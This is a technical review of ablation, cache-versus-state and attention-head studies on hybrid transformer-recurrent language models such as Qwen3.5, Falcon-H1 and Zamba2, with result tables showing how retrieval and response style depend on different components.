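In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) switched off each layer type separately in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a sequential hybrid, and Falcon-H1-0.5B, a parallel one. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and accuracy on four tests, including ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), GSM8K (maths word problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the right ending for a short passage).

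| Model and condition | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | GSM8K (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, intact | 7.6 | 48.9 | 74.2 | 35.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5, recurrence off | 268,337 | 25.0 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3.5, attention off | 625 | 21.4 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 34.1 |
| Falcon-H1, intact | 5.6 | 56.8 | 73.6 | 40.0 | 51.2 |
| Falcon-H1, recurrence off | 295 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 3.0 | 26.5 |
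| Falcon-H1, attention off | 17.7 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 36.9 |

Switching off Qwen's recurrent layers raises its perplexity about 35,200-fold, to 268,337. That is as bad as picking each token at random from 268,337 options, so Qwen no longer works as a language model. Switching off its attention layers instead raises perplexity 82-fold. Falcon's perplexity rises 53-fold without recurrence and 3.2-fold without attention.

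Of the four accuracy tests, only HellaSwag can show whether losing attention or losing recurrence is worse, because either ablation leaves the models close to the floor on the other three. On HellaSwag's 2,000 questions, both models fell almost to guessing without recurrence but stayed clearly above it without attention, which agrees with the perplexity results. The experiment supplies only half of a double dissociation, because neither measure tests exact retrieval and the prompts were short.

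### How much of the damage is due to layer type?

The 35,200-fold rise in Qwen is weaker evidence for the importance of recurrence than its size suggests, because three quarters of the model's layers are recurrent. When Borobia and colleagues instead removed 18 randomly chosen layers, a mix of both types, perplexity averaged about 1.75 million, more than six times as high as when they removed the 18 recurrent layers. The rise may therefore reflect the number of layers removed rather than anything special about recurrence.

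Removing all six attention layers does more harm than removing six random layers that leave the model's sensitive first layer in place. Perplexity was 625 without the attention layers and averaged 350 across the random controls that kept the first layer. The average across all the random controls was 41,154, and the researchers cautiously read the gap between that and 625 as a sign of redundancy. But almost all of that average comes from the one control that removed the first layer.

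The comparison is fairer in Falcon, because both ablations switch off 36 branches at the same depths. The 53-fold increase without recurrence, compared with 3.2-fold without attention, is therefore better evidence that ordinary prediction depends more on recurrence, although the two branches of a block may differ in size. The result is for one model with half a billion parameters.

Borobia and colleagues also tested how the damage varies with depth. They divided Falcon into thirds and switched off one type of branch in one third at a time.

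| Branches off | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 40.0 | 51.2 |
| Recurrent, early third | 25.5 | 2.0 | 27.4 |
| Recurrent, middle third | 45.4 | 28.0 | 45.7 |
| Recurrent, late third | 53.8 | 16.0 | 48.5 |
| Attention, early third | 27.8 | 4.0 | 44.2 |
| Attention, middle third | 44.1 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
| Attention, late third | 55.3 | 26.0 | 49.2 |

On MMLU, depth matters far more than layer type. Switching off either type of branch in the early third of the model brings the score close to chance, while switching off either in the late third lowers it by only a few points. On HellaSwag, type also matters in the early third, where the score falls to 27.4% without recurrence but only to 44.2% without attention. Comparing the two types across a whole model doesn't show these effects of depth, and the whole-model difference on HellaSwag probably comes mostly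 from the early blocks.

The early recurrent branches might matter for many reasons. For example, switching them off might remove information that later attention layers need for a lookup, or it might damage the model's language ability in general. These tests do not distinguish between those two explanations.

Switching off attention in the middle third of the blocks reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero, while switching off recurrence there left it at 28%. The researchers suggest that attention in these blocks is critical for chains of mathematical reasoning. Failed retrieval would also explain the result, because a model has to fetch the numbers from the problem at each step. These runs used only 50 problems, but a gap between 0 and 14 correct answers is unlikely to be chance.

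Removing single layers from Qwen gives a different ranking from removing a whole layer type. Removing attention layer 15 caused the largest average drop on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, ahead of the sensitive first layer, which is recurrent. Attention layers 7 and 3 were also among the more important layers, so half of Qwen's six attention layers stood out in this test. This suggests that recurrence dominates the perplexity results partly because Qwen has many more recurrent layers, and that individual attention layers can matter just as much as individual recurrent ones.

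Of the four claims, these experiments mainly count against a strong version of specificity. Without attention, both models predict ordinary text worse and choose fewer correct endings on HellaSwag. Retrieval could still explain part of that loss, since predicting ordinary text also takes some recall. The results don't settle the local-mixing claim. Removing the recurrent layers severely worsens prediction, but this could happen whether those layers combine neighbouring words or carry information across the whole text. The experiment didn't vary the distance between the words the model had to relate.

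### A double dissociation in Qwen3.5

Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, switched off either attention or recurrence in the Qwen3.5 model family and recorded how much the loss rose on two kinds of text. One was a set of questions whose answers the model had to recall from a passage. The other was PG19, a collection of books, which they used to measure ordinary language modelling.

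| Layer type off | Rise in loss, retrieval questions | Rise in loss, language modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Recurrence | 1.5 | 3.7 |

Switching off attention harms retrieval more than switching off recurrence does, and the reverse is true for language modelling. This reversal doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the loss. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the rise of 5.3 in retrieval loss without attention divides the typical probability of a correct token by about 200, and the rise of 1.5 without recurrence divides it by about 4.5. For language modelling, the probability falls by a factor of about 4 without attention and about 40 without recurrence.

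The layer counts strengthen the retrieval half of this result. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 used in the team's other experiments has 24 recurrent layers and only 8 attention layers, yet switching off attention hurt retrieval more. Language modelling got worse without recurrence than without attention, but that could simply be because more layers were removed.

These factors are close to those for Falcon, whose perplexity rose 3.2-fold without attention and 53-fold without recurrence. They are far below the 82-fold and 35,200-fold increases in the smaller Qwen3.5. If Lee, Singh and colleagues left the MLPs running, much of the damage in the smaller Qwen may come from the loss of its MLPs, which were removed along with its mixers. Model size and the choice of text could also contribute.

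The crossover supports the claim that retrieval depends more on attention than on recurrence. It doesn't show that attention is necessary, because a loss measurement doesn't show whether any retrieval survives. The specificity claim has weaker support, because language-modelling perplexity also rises about fourfold when attention is off, although recall within the books may account for some of the increase.

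Lee, Singh and colleagues interpret the language-modelling result as evidence that recurrent layers combine information from across the context. But recurrent layers that only blended neighbouring words could be just as important for predicting the text of a book, so the measurement can't show that their interpretation is right, and it neither supports nor contradicts the local-mixing claim.

The rise of 1.5 on retrieval questions when the recurrent layers are switched off does not by itself show that these layers take part in retrieval, although we might expect no rise if they contributed nothing. Switching them off also damages the model's general command of language, which it needs to understand the question, and the rise on ordinary text was more than twice as large. This general damage could explain the entire rise on retrieval questions, or part of the rise could come from attention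 layers receiving the wrong query.

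## What do the attention cache and the recurrent state each carry forward?

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested several hybrids by removing only what one layer type had stored about the earlier text while leaving every layer running. This is a narrower test than switching off a layer type. The models relied on the KV cache to reproduce exact items, while the language and tone of their answers depended mainly on the recurrent state, with some exceptions among the larger models.

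### Keeping only one of the two memories

Their method, split-prefill, cuts a prompt into a context, such as a list of rooms, and a query about it.

1. The model processes the context normally, which fills a KV cache and a recurrent state.
2. The experimenter keeps both memories, only the KV cache, or only the recurrent state. A discarded state becomes zero, and a discarded cache becomes empty.
3. The model processes the query with all its layers on and writes an answer.

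The recurrent state includes the few recent inputs that the short convolutions store. Attention can still look back within the query, and the recurrent layers still build a state from it, so the model lacks only one of its memories of the context.

Many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when the query arrives as one block of tokens. The state-only condition in this experiment then tests a model with no memory, and its failure looks like evidence that the state is useless. The researchers checked that restoring the state changed each model's logits. In one model, the logits did not change at all until the researchers fed in the query token by token.

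The experiments used four tasks. In key lookup, the context is a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries and the query is for one value. In list indexing, the query is for the word at a given position in a list of 4 to 10 words. In the language task, the context includes an instruction to answer only in a certain language, and a classifier identifies the language of the reply. In the persona task, the context describes a character such as a pirate, the query is neutral, and another language model judges whether the reply is in character. The table gives scores between 0 and 1, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

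| Model and task | Both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, key lookup | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, list indexing | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 0.98 (0.96–0.99) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, language | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.01 (0.01–0.02) | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, persona | 0.69 (0.66–0.72) | 0.14 (0.12–0.16) | 0.49 (0.46–0.53) |
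| Falcon-H1-3B, key lookup | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Falcon-H1-3B, list indexing | 0.96 (0.94–0.97) | 0.83 (0.79–0.86) | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) |
| Falcon-H1-3B, language | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.01 (0.00–0.01) | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) |
| Falcon-H1-3B, persona | 0.71 (0.68–0.73) | 0.06 (0.05–0.08) | 0.28 (0.25–0.31) |

Both models show a crossover: the retrieval tasks need the cache, and the language and persona tasks depend more on the state.

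The zeros come from 600 prompts per task. Resampling only failures always gives failures, so a zero-width interval overstates the certainty. Still, a true success rate above about 0.5% is unlikely. Retrieval also failed with very short dictionaries and lists, so the size of the state alone does not explain the failures.

A score of zero is lower than we would expect even from a poor memory. A model that retained the words of a list but not their order could pick one at random and be right 10% to 25% of the time. The scoring may hide some of what the state holds, because it counted only the first word of the reply. A reply that began "The word is" would score zero even if the correct word came next.

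### Does the pattern hold in other hybrids?

Afendulev and colleagues also tested larger Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 models, Kimi-Linear-48B, OLMo-Hybrid-7B and Jamba2-3B. State-only retrieval was zero in all of them except Falcon-H1-34B, which got 2% of the list questions right. The language and persona results varied more.

| Model | Language, cache only | Language, state only | Persona, cache only | Persona, state only |
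|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Jamba2-3B | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

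In the Falcon family, state-only scores fall and cache-only scores rise with model size. The cache preserves persona slightly better than the recurrent state in the 7-billion-parameter model and clearly better in the 34-billion-parameter model. The largest Qwen and Falcon models had only one run each, but the trend is consistent across the three Falcon sizes. The claim that persona depends mainly on the recurrent state therefore fits the sequential hybrids in this set better than Falcon's parallel design.

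### Pairing one context's cache with another's state

A model does not normally reach the middle of a prompt with one memory full and the other empty, so this unnatural combination could cause some of the losses. Afendulev and colleagues reduced the problem with a second method, state-swap, in which both memories come from real contexts. Each context contains a dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. The two contexts give different values for the same key and specify different languages.

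In a simplified version of the experiment, the instruction in context A is to answer only in French, and Ann is in room 5. In context B, the instruction is to answer only in German, and Ann is in room 7. The model processes each context separately. The experimenter then combines the cache from one with the state from the other and asks, "Which room is Ann in?"

| KV cache | Recurrent state | Answer |
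|---|---|---|
| A | A | Ann est dans la salle 5. |
| B | B | Ann ist in Raum 7. |
| A | B | Ann ist in Raum 5. |
| B | A | Ann est dans la salle 7. |

When the attention cache comes from one context and the recurrent state from another, the model names the room from the cache's context in the language of the state's context. Qwen3.5-4B did this in all 600 mixed trials, 300 in each direction, and Falcon-H1-3B did it in about 99%. In all nine models, the room matched the cache in essentially every trial. The language matched the state less reliably in the larger Falcon models, at 87% to 89% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 71% to 72% in the 34-billion-parameter model.

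The swap also helps explain why Falcon-H1-3B scored only 0.64 on key lookup with an empty state. The model found the right value almost every time with a state from the wrong dictionary, so the empty state probably lowered the score by disrupting the lookup, not by removing information about the entries. The comparison is not exact, because the swap test accepted the right value anywhere in the reply.

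This result supports part of the exclusivity claim. Whatever the recurrent state from context B held about Ann being in room 7 did not change which room the model named. It could still have had smaller effects, such as the shifts in answer odds that Kale and colleagues measured after replacing recurrent memories. The recurrent layers also ran normally while the model processed both contexts and the query. They could have helped prepare the cache entries and the query that searched them, so the swap does not test exclusivity on the broad reading.

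The language result has a similar limit. The cache contained an instruction to use French and the state reflected one to use German, so the experiment shows only which memory determines the output language when the two conflict. The cache might still influence the language when the state reflects no conflicting instruction. An experimenter could test this by combining the cache from context A with the state from a context that doesn't mention a language.

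### What does an empty state disrupt?

A result from Kvedaras and Rasymas seems to contradict the high cache-only scores. They translate one model's memories into another's format, so that the second model can continue a conversation without reading it again. Qwen3.8-27B found every needle when both memories were translated from Qwen3.5-27B, but found none in 40 prompts when either memory was empty.

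The results probably differ because the researchers cut the prompt at different points. Afendulev and colleagues cut it before the query, so the recurrent layers could still read the question and build a new state from it. Kvedaras and Rasymas cut it after the question, leaving only the final marker for the model to process. Emptying the state therefore also removed the recurrent layers' record of the question and of the point the conversation had reached. In a test of conversational question answering, 237 of 300 replies with an empty state began a new system turn instead of answering. A model that no longer continues the conversation will fail a needle test even if its attention layers can still find the needle.

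Copying a state can also transfer a model's response habits. Qwen3.5 begins 32% of its answers on that question-answering test with a space, while Qwen3.8 never does. When Qwen3.8 continued from translated attention entries and a copied Qwen3.5 state, it began 28% of its answers with a space. Adjusting the state to resemble Qwen3.8's own removed the habit. When the transfer ran in the opposite direction, Qwen3.5 refused to reveal 6 of 100 access codes hidden as needles in the text, although it never refused when it had read the text itself. These results fit the idea that the state affects how a model responds, but they cover only two habits in one pair of models.

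Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond K/V Caches*, compared the two memories on the continuation of ordinary documents. They translated the memories of Qwen3.5-4B for use by Qwen3.5-27B. They then measured the KL divergence between the larger model's next-token probabilities when using the translated memories and its probabilities after reading the text itself. KL divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. Next, they replaced parts of the translated memory with the larger model's own.

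| Memory replaced with the model's own | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.593 |
| Attention cache | 0.335 |
| Recurrent state | 0.101 |
| Both | 0.017 |

Restoring the recurrent state improved prediction of the next few tokens of ordinary text more than restoring the attention cache did. This agrees with the ablations in which text prediction got worse without recurrence than without attention, but here all the layers stayed on. The gap partly depends on how well each memory had been translated, since replacing a badly translated one brings a larger improvement. The test also used only 18 documents.

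### Naming a language without using it

Afendulev and colleagues found that a model can have an instruction in its cache without following it. In one of their examples, the context is "Answer only in French." With only the cache, the model replies "Hello!" to "Hello, how are you?" but answers "French" when asked which language it should answer in. With only the recurrent state, it replies "Bonjour!" to the greeting and "Français" to the question.

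They repeated the question about language for 20 languages and recorded whether the model named each language in English or in the language itself.

| Model | Cache only: English name | Cache only: own name | State only: English name | State only: own name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 50% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 55% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 100% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
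| Falcon-H1-34B | 35% | 5% | 65% | 10% |

The Qwen models and Falcon-H1-7B fit the example, though the smaller Qwen named the language in English only half the time. Falcon-H1-3B does not fit, because it gave the language's own name more often with the cache than with the state. In Falcon-H1-34B, the state alone produced the English name in 65% of cases, compared with 35% for the cache.

Even the answer "Français" shows that the recurrent state carried information about which language the instruction named. But the model could give this answer without looking up the instruction. If the state already makes French words more likely, "Français" is the natural answer to a question about the language of the conversation. This would not help the model look up an arbitrary value in a dictionary.

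### False recognition

Even if the recurrent state cannot return a list item, it may hold a vaguer trace of the list. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with two methods from research on human memory, both of which require judging whether an exact word was in a list.

The first uses related words. A list might contain "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep", and the models are asked whether "sleep" was in it. The controls are absent words unrelated to the list and words that were in it. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

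| Model and memory | Related word, absent | Unrelated word, absent | Word present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, cache only | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, state only | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, cache only | 5% | 1% | 71% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, state only | 45% | 0% | 72% |

With only the recurrent state, the models often accepted a related word but rarely an unrelated one, so they were not just accepting every word. With only the attention cache, they almost never accepted an absent word but missed 29% of the words that were present. With both, they made almost no mistakes of either kind.

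The way a recurrent layer reads its memory could produce this error. Suppose the query for "sleep" overlaps by 0.3 with the key of each of nine related words, where an exact match counts as 1. Without a softmax, the nine weak matches add up to 2.7, more than one exact match. In attention, if an exact match scores 6, as in the room-number example, and each weak match scores 1.8, the softmax gives the exact match about seven times the weight of all nine weak matches together. Afendulev and colleagues did not test whether this happens inside the models.

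The other method uses compound words. The list contains "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the model must say whether "sunlight" was on it. The controls include lists with only one of the two parts of "sunlight".

| Model and memory | Both parts | First part only | Second part only | Neither part | Word present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, cache only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, state only | 32% | 18% | 5% | 10% | 53% |
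| Falcon-H1-3B, cache only | 1% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 65% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, state only | 15% | 6% | 4% | 1% | 30% |

Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of words but loses how they were combined. In Qwen3.5-4B, the false acceptance rate was 10% when neither part of a word was in the list. Having the first part in the list added 8 points and having the second subtracted 5, which predicts a rate of 13% with both, but the actual rate was 32%. In Falcon-H1-3B, the predicted rate was 9% and the actual rate was 15%. However, a word like "sunlight" is also related in meaning to the words that contain its parts, "sunflower" and "moonlight", so this may partly be the same effect as in the first test.

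Neither effect holds uniformly across the larger models. With only the recurrent state, Falcon-H1-7B often wrongly accepted even unrelated words. Qwen3.5-27B accepted related words 29% of the time with either memory. With only the state, it accepted compounds about as often when one part was present as when both were.

The recurrent state still holds information about the list even when list-indexing scores are zero. With only this state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 98% of the words in the related lists and only 10% of unrelated absent words, so it could recognise words as familiar even though it could not identify the third word.

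### Is the recurrent state a short-term memory?

The swap experiment suggests that the attention cache and the recurrent state differ in what the model can use them for, and not only in how far back they reach. The dictionary and the language instruction are in the same short context, so they are about equally old when the query arrives. If attention were simply the long-term memory and the recurrent state a buffer for recent text, we would expect the value and the language to come from the same context, but they come from different ones.

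This also counts against the simple claim that recurrent layers only blend neighbouring words, since an instruction about language affects the whole reply. But the contexts were too short to show that the state can hold an instruction over thousands of tokens. The state may not even need to hold the instruction throughout the query, because a recurrent layer could pass it to the first few query tokens and the attention layers could carry it from there to the answer.

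Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, provide evidence on longer texts. To save memory when several requests share the same opening text, their system keeps the full KV cache but rebuilds the recurrent state from a sample of recent tokens. It saves the recurrent layers' input vectors for the last four tokens of every 64-token block, then reruns the recurrence on the most recent of these. Sixteen saved tokens span about 256 tokens of text, and 512 span about 8,200. The table gives each model's scores as a percentage of its score after processing the whole text normally.

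| Saved tokens used | Qwen3.5-4B, questions | Qwen3.5-4B, RULER | OLMo-Hybrid-7B, questions | OLMo-Hybrid-7B, RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| 128 | 100% | 99.7% | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| 512 | not tested | not tested | 95.9% | 91.4% |

Qwen3.5-4B hardly needs older recurrent memory for these tests, even on texts of tens of thousands of tokens. OLMo-Hybrid-7B depends on it more. On 16,000-token texts that require following a chain of variable assignments, it kept 38.5% of its normal score with 16 saved tokens and 91.8% with 512. Both models use Gated DeltaNet layers, so the type of recurrence alone doesn't determine how far back a hybrid uses its state.

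The Qwen result is some of the best evidence for the local-mixing claim, but it does not show that the state carries nothing from distant text. The saved vectors came from a normal run over the whole text, so attention and earlier recurrent layers had already added information from further back. If an instruction at the start of a document had affected the vectors of recent tokens, replaying those tokens would restore the instruction's effect. Liu, Jin and colleagues also did not test response language or persona, which Afendulev and colleagues found depend most on the state.

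The same layer can also combine neighbouring tokens and then store the result for longer. Cai and colleagues erased the short convolutions' stored inputs in Qwen3.5-9B, let the model process four more tokens, and then restored either the convolutions' inputs or the recurrent state. Four tokens later, the KL divergence from a normal run was 0.070 with the convolutions' inputs restored and 0.007 with the state restored. The convolutions had already replaced the erased inputs with new ones by then, but the disruption had left errors in the state.

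### Which layers' memories matter?

Afendulev and colleagues also split each of Qwen3.5-4B's memories by depth. When they kept the whole recurrent state but only the lower half of the attention layers' caches, the model still followed instructions about language and persona but could no longer retrieve information. When they kept all the caches but only the lower half of the recurrent states, the model could still retrieve information but stopped following those instructions.

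The experiment supports the claim that retrieval needs the attention cache, and response style the recurrent state, of at least one layer in the upper half of the model. The researchers conclude that retrieval needs the full cache and style needs the full state, but they never kept only the upper half's memories, so the lower layers' memories may not be necessary. Retrieval could depend on the cache of a single upper attention layer, or even on a few heads within it.

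## Which attention heads perform the lookup?

Researchers who examined models head by head found that much of the lookup depends on a few heads. Bick and colleagues traced it to pairs of heads that work in sequence. They found these pairs first in a transformer and then in purely recurrent models. In a hybrid, they found attention heads performing the second step.

### Gathering and aggregating

One of their test prompts is a dictionary with one entry per line: present:50, institute:0, scallops:84, neuropsychiatry:67. It ends with "The value of the key 'scallops' is". The model finds the answer in two steps:

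1. A gather head collects each entry at the end of its line. At the line break after "scallops:84", it reads the tokens of that line and adds a summary of them to the line break's vector. The other line breaks receive summaries of their own lines.
2. An aggregate head in a later layer acts at the last token of the prompt. It compares the name in the question with the summaries, puts most of its weight on the line break that matches, and copies the 84 from there.

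A multiple-choice question works the same way. The line break after "B. Access Point" collects the letter and the text of the option, and the aggregate head picks the line break of the best option.

The gathering step only needs tokens from the same line, so a recurrent layer might do it well. The aggregating step requires picking one line out of many, possibly from far back, which recurrent layers do poorly.

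### How did the researchers find the heads?

Bick and colleagues removed layers one by one from the top of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer transformer, and tracked its scores on MMLU and on six tests of knowledge and common sense, including HellaSwag and ARC. Scores on the six tests declined steadily, but the MMLU score stayed level until removing one particular layer made it collapse.

The smallest pruned model that still did well has 18 layers and about 4 billion parameters. Removing its layers one at a time showed that its MMLU score depended on the last two, and removing single heads narrowed this down to one gather head and one aggregate head. The model scored 66.3% with every other head in those two layers switched off.

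The team repeated the procedure on two purely recurrent models. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, and Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba layer, whose channels serve as heads. The table gives the pruned models' scores on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%.

| Pruned model | Gather + aggregate heads kept | Both on (%) | Gather off (%) | Aggregate off (%) | Both off (%) |
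|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

The recurrent models need more heads for the same job, and they keep part of their score when one of the two steps is missing. Their heads are also less precise. The gather heads also attend to tokens outside the line, and the aggregate heads also attend to tokens next to the line breaks.

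The researchers tested whether the recurrent models work in these two steps by restricting what the heads could read. Gather heads could combine only tokens within one answer option, and aggregate heads could read only the summaries. The researchers report that accuracy did not change. Recurrent heads can therefore do the whole lookup in short prompts, though less sharply than attention heads.

### Do full models depend on single heads?

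The full model depends less on any single head than the pruned Llama does. Its accuracy on 20-entry dictionaries fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head, so other heads can evidently do some of the same work. The aggregate head mattered more as the dictionaries grew.

To find those other heads, Bick and colleagues switched off each head in turn, ranked the heads by how much each one's loss hurt performance on the dictionary task, and disabled the top-ranked ones together. They did this in the transformer, in Llamba, and in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. In Zamba2-7B, they disabled only attention heads. SWDE tests how well a model extracts facts from web pages.

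| Model | Heads off | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | SWDE (%) | Six knowledge tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 90.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 38.1 | 9.4 | 79.5 | 64.8 |
| Llamba-8B | 0 | 60.7 | not tested | 20.0 | 69.1 |
| Llamba-8B | 30 | 58.1 | not tested | 18.1 | 68.2 |
| Zamba2-7B | 0 | 65.1 | 60.5 | 91.7 | 70.6 |
| Zamba2-7B | 20 | 57.3 | 27.6 | 75.1 | 67.5 |
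| Zamba2-7B | 60 | 36.2 | 7.2 | 39.6 | 66.5 |

Twenty heads are about 2% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling them lowers scores by 30 points on MMLU and by fewer than four on the knowledge tests, so these heads matter much more for some tasks than for others. The team did not disable random heads for comparison, which would have shown how much of the drop comes from losing any 20 heads.

Llamba-8B's performance hardly drops when heads are disabled. Bick and colleagues take this as a sign that the model spreads retrieval over many weak heads that can replace each other. This may be right for that model, but the 3-billion-parameter Llamba lost 11 points on MMLU with 30 heads disabled. Llamba-8B's score on SWDE also had little room to fall, since it started at 20%.

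### Which step does attention take over in a hybrid?

A more targeted experiment on Zamba2-7B tested the aggregation step alone. The researchers chose nine attention heads that were important for MMLU and blocked their attention only at the last token of the prompt. They could still gather information at earlier tokens, and all the recurrent layers ran normally. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9% on MMLU but stayed at about 70% on the knowledge tests.

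Bick and colleagues conclude that attention performs the aggregation in hybrids. The evidence is good for this model, because the recurrent layers were intact and still did not make up for the loss. But the score stayed ten points above guessing, so something else may aggregate a little. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* describes small hybrids in which the recurrent layers took over retrieval, so training can also lead to a different arrangement.

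The experiment does not show which layers gather information into the summaries that the nine heads normally read. Attention at earlier tokens could do this, or the Mamba-2 layers could. If the Mamba-2 layers do it, the lookup depends on both layer types, and the exclusivity claim is false on the broad reading even though attention does all the selecting.

### Swapping heads between a transformer and a recurrent model

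The team also trained each Mamba-2 layer of a new Llamba-8B separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then stacked the layers without training them together. The stacked model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to the transformer's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where the transformer scored 67%.

Next, they put the transformer's original layers back one at a time. Most layers made no difference or lowered the MMLU score. Restoring layer 17, which contains the aggregate head from the pruning experiment, raised the score to 50%. Restoring only that head gave 44%, and adding a second head from the same layer brought it to 50%.

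Two heads therefore account for all of the layer's benefit and half of the 34-point gap. Bick and colleagues go further and attribute the gap between transformers and recurrent models to just a few heads. The remaining half of the 34-point gap may have another cause, although a model whose layers never trained together could have faults that an ordinary recurrent model doesn't.

### What do multiple-choice tests measure?

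MMLU requires the model to answer with a letter from the prompt, whereas the knowledge tests compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. This explains how losing a few heads can ruin the MMLU score and leave the knowledge scores almost unchanged.

Bick and colleagues conclude that MMLU depends mainly on retrieval and needs little knowledge, because the pruned Llama scored 66% on MMLU but only 39% on the knowledge tests, where guessing gives about 33%. However, retrieving an answer's letter doesn't determine which answer is correct, so a model that gets two thirds of the questions right must still contain a good deal of knowledge. Pruning may have lowered the knowledge scores without removing this knowledge, if the upper layers were needed to turn it into probabilities for whole sentences.

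It is safer to draw the narrower conclusion that a model can fail the test even when it stores the information needed to answer, because it cannot retrieve the letter. The format also matters in ARC-Challenge, which has a usual form that scores the answer texts and a chat form that requires the model to write its answer. Disabling 20 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the usual score from 54.9% to 47.3% and the chat score from 84.3% to 49.3%. The chat form also requires an exact match, so badly formatted answers could account for some of the extra loss.

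*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes the random-head control for a related exam, MMLU-ProX, though in a transformer. In English, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.6% intact, 42.9% with random heads masked and 39.9% with retrieval heads masked. Averaged over five languages, masking random heads lowered the score by 3.3 points and masking retrieval heads lowered it by 3.2. Masking a different group of heads lowered it by 11.5 points, so the exam did depend on particular heads, but not the ones labelled as retrieval heads.

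These results make it more plausible that Jamba collapsed on MMLU without attention because it could not fetch the answer letter. Michalak and Abreu reported that Jamba scored well with only the five lowest-entropy heads in each layer, which would also make sense if those heads included the ones that fetch the letter. A hybrid's MMLU score after an ablation therefore partly measures retrieval, and a drop in it does not show that attention layers store knowledge or do the reasoning.

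### Building a hybrid around ten heads

If a few heads do most of the retrieval, a hybrid could keep those and make everything else recurrent. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, tried this with Llama-3.2-1B, a transformer with 512 attention heads:

1. They set the output of each head to zero in turn and ranked the heads by the loss of accuracy on the dictionary task.
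2. They kept the top-ranked heads unchanged and replaced all the others with recurrent heads based on Mamba-2.
3. They trained the new model on 12 billion tokens to reproduce the behaviour of a full transformer.

The table shows the results for different numbers of retained heads. The last row is the original model.

| Attention heads | Dictionary (%) | SWDE (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | Knowledge tests (% of original) |
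|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 39.2 | 101.4 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 40.3 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 34.4 | 42.1 | 101.3 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 34.0 | 43.0 | 101.9 |
| 512 | 99.3 | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.0 | 100 |

With ten attention heads, or 2% of the total, the hybrid reaches 95% of the original model's average score on five retrieval-heavy tests. One of the five is the dictionary task, which the researchers had used to choose the heads. On the other four (SWDE, GSM8K, MMLU and predicting the last word of a passage), the ten heads raise the hybrid's average from 66% to 93% of the original's.

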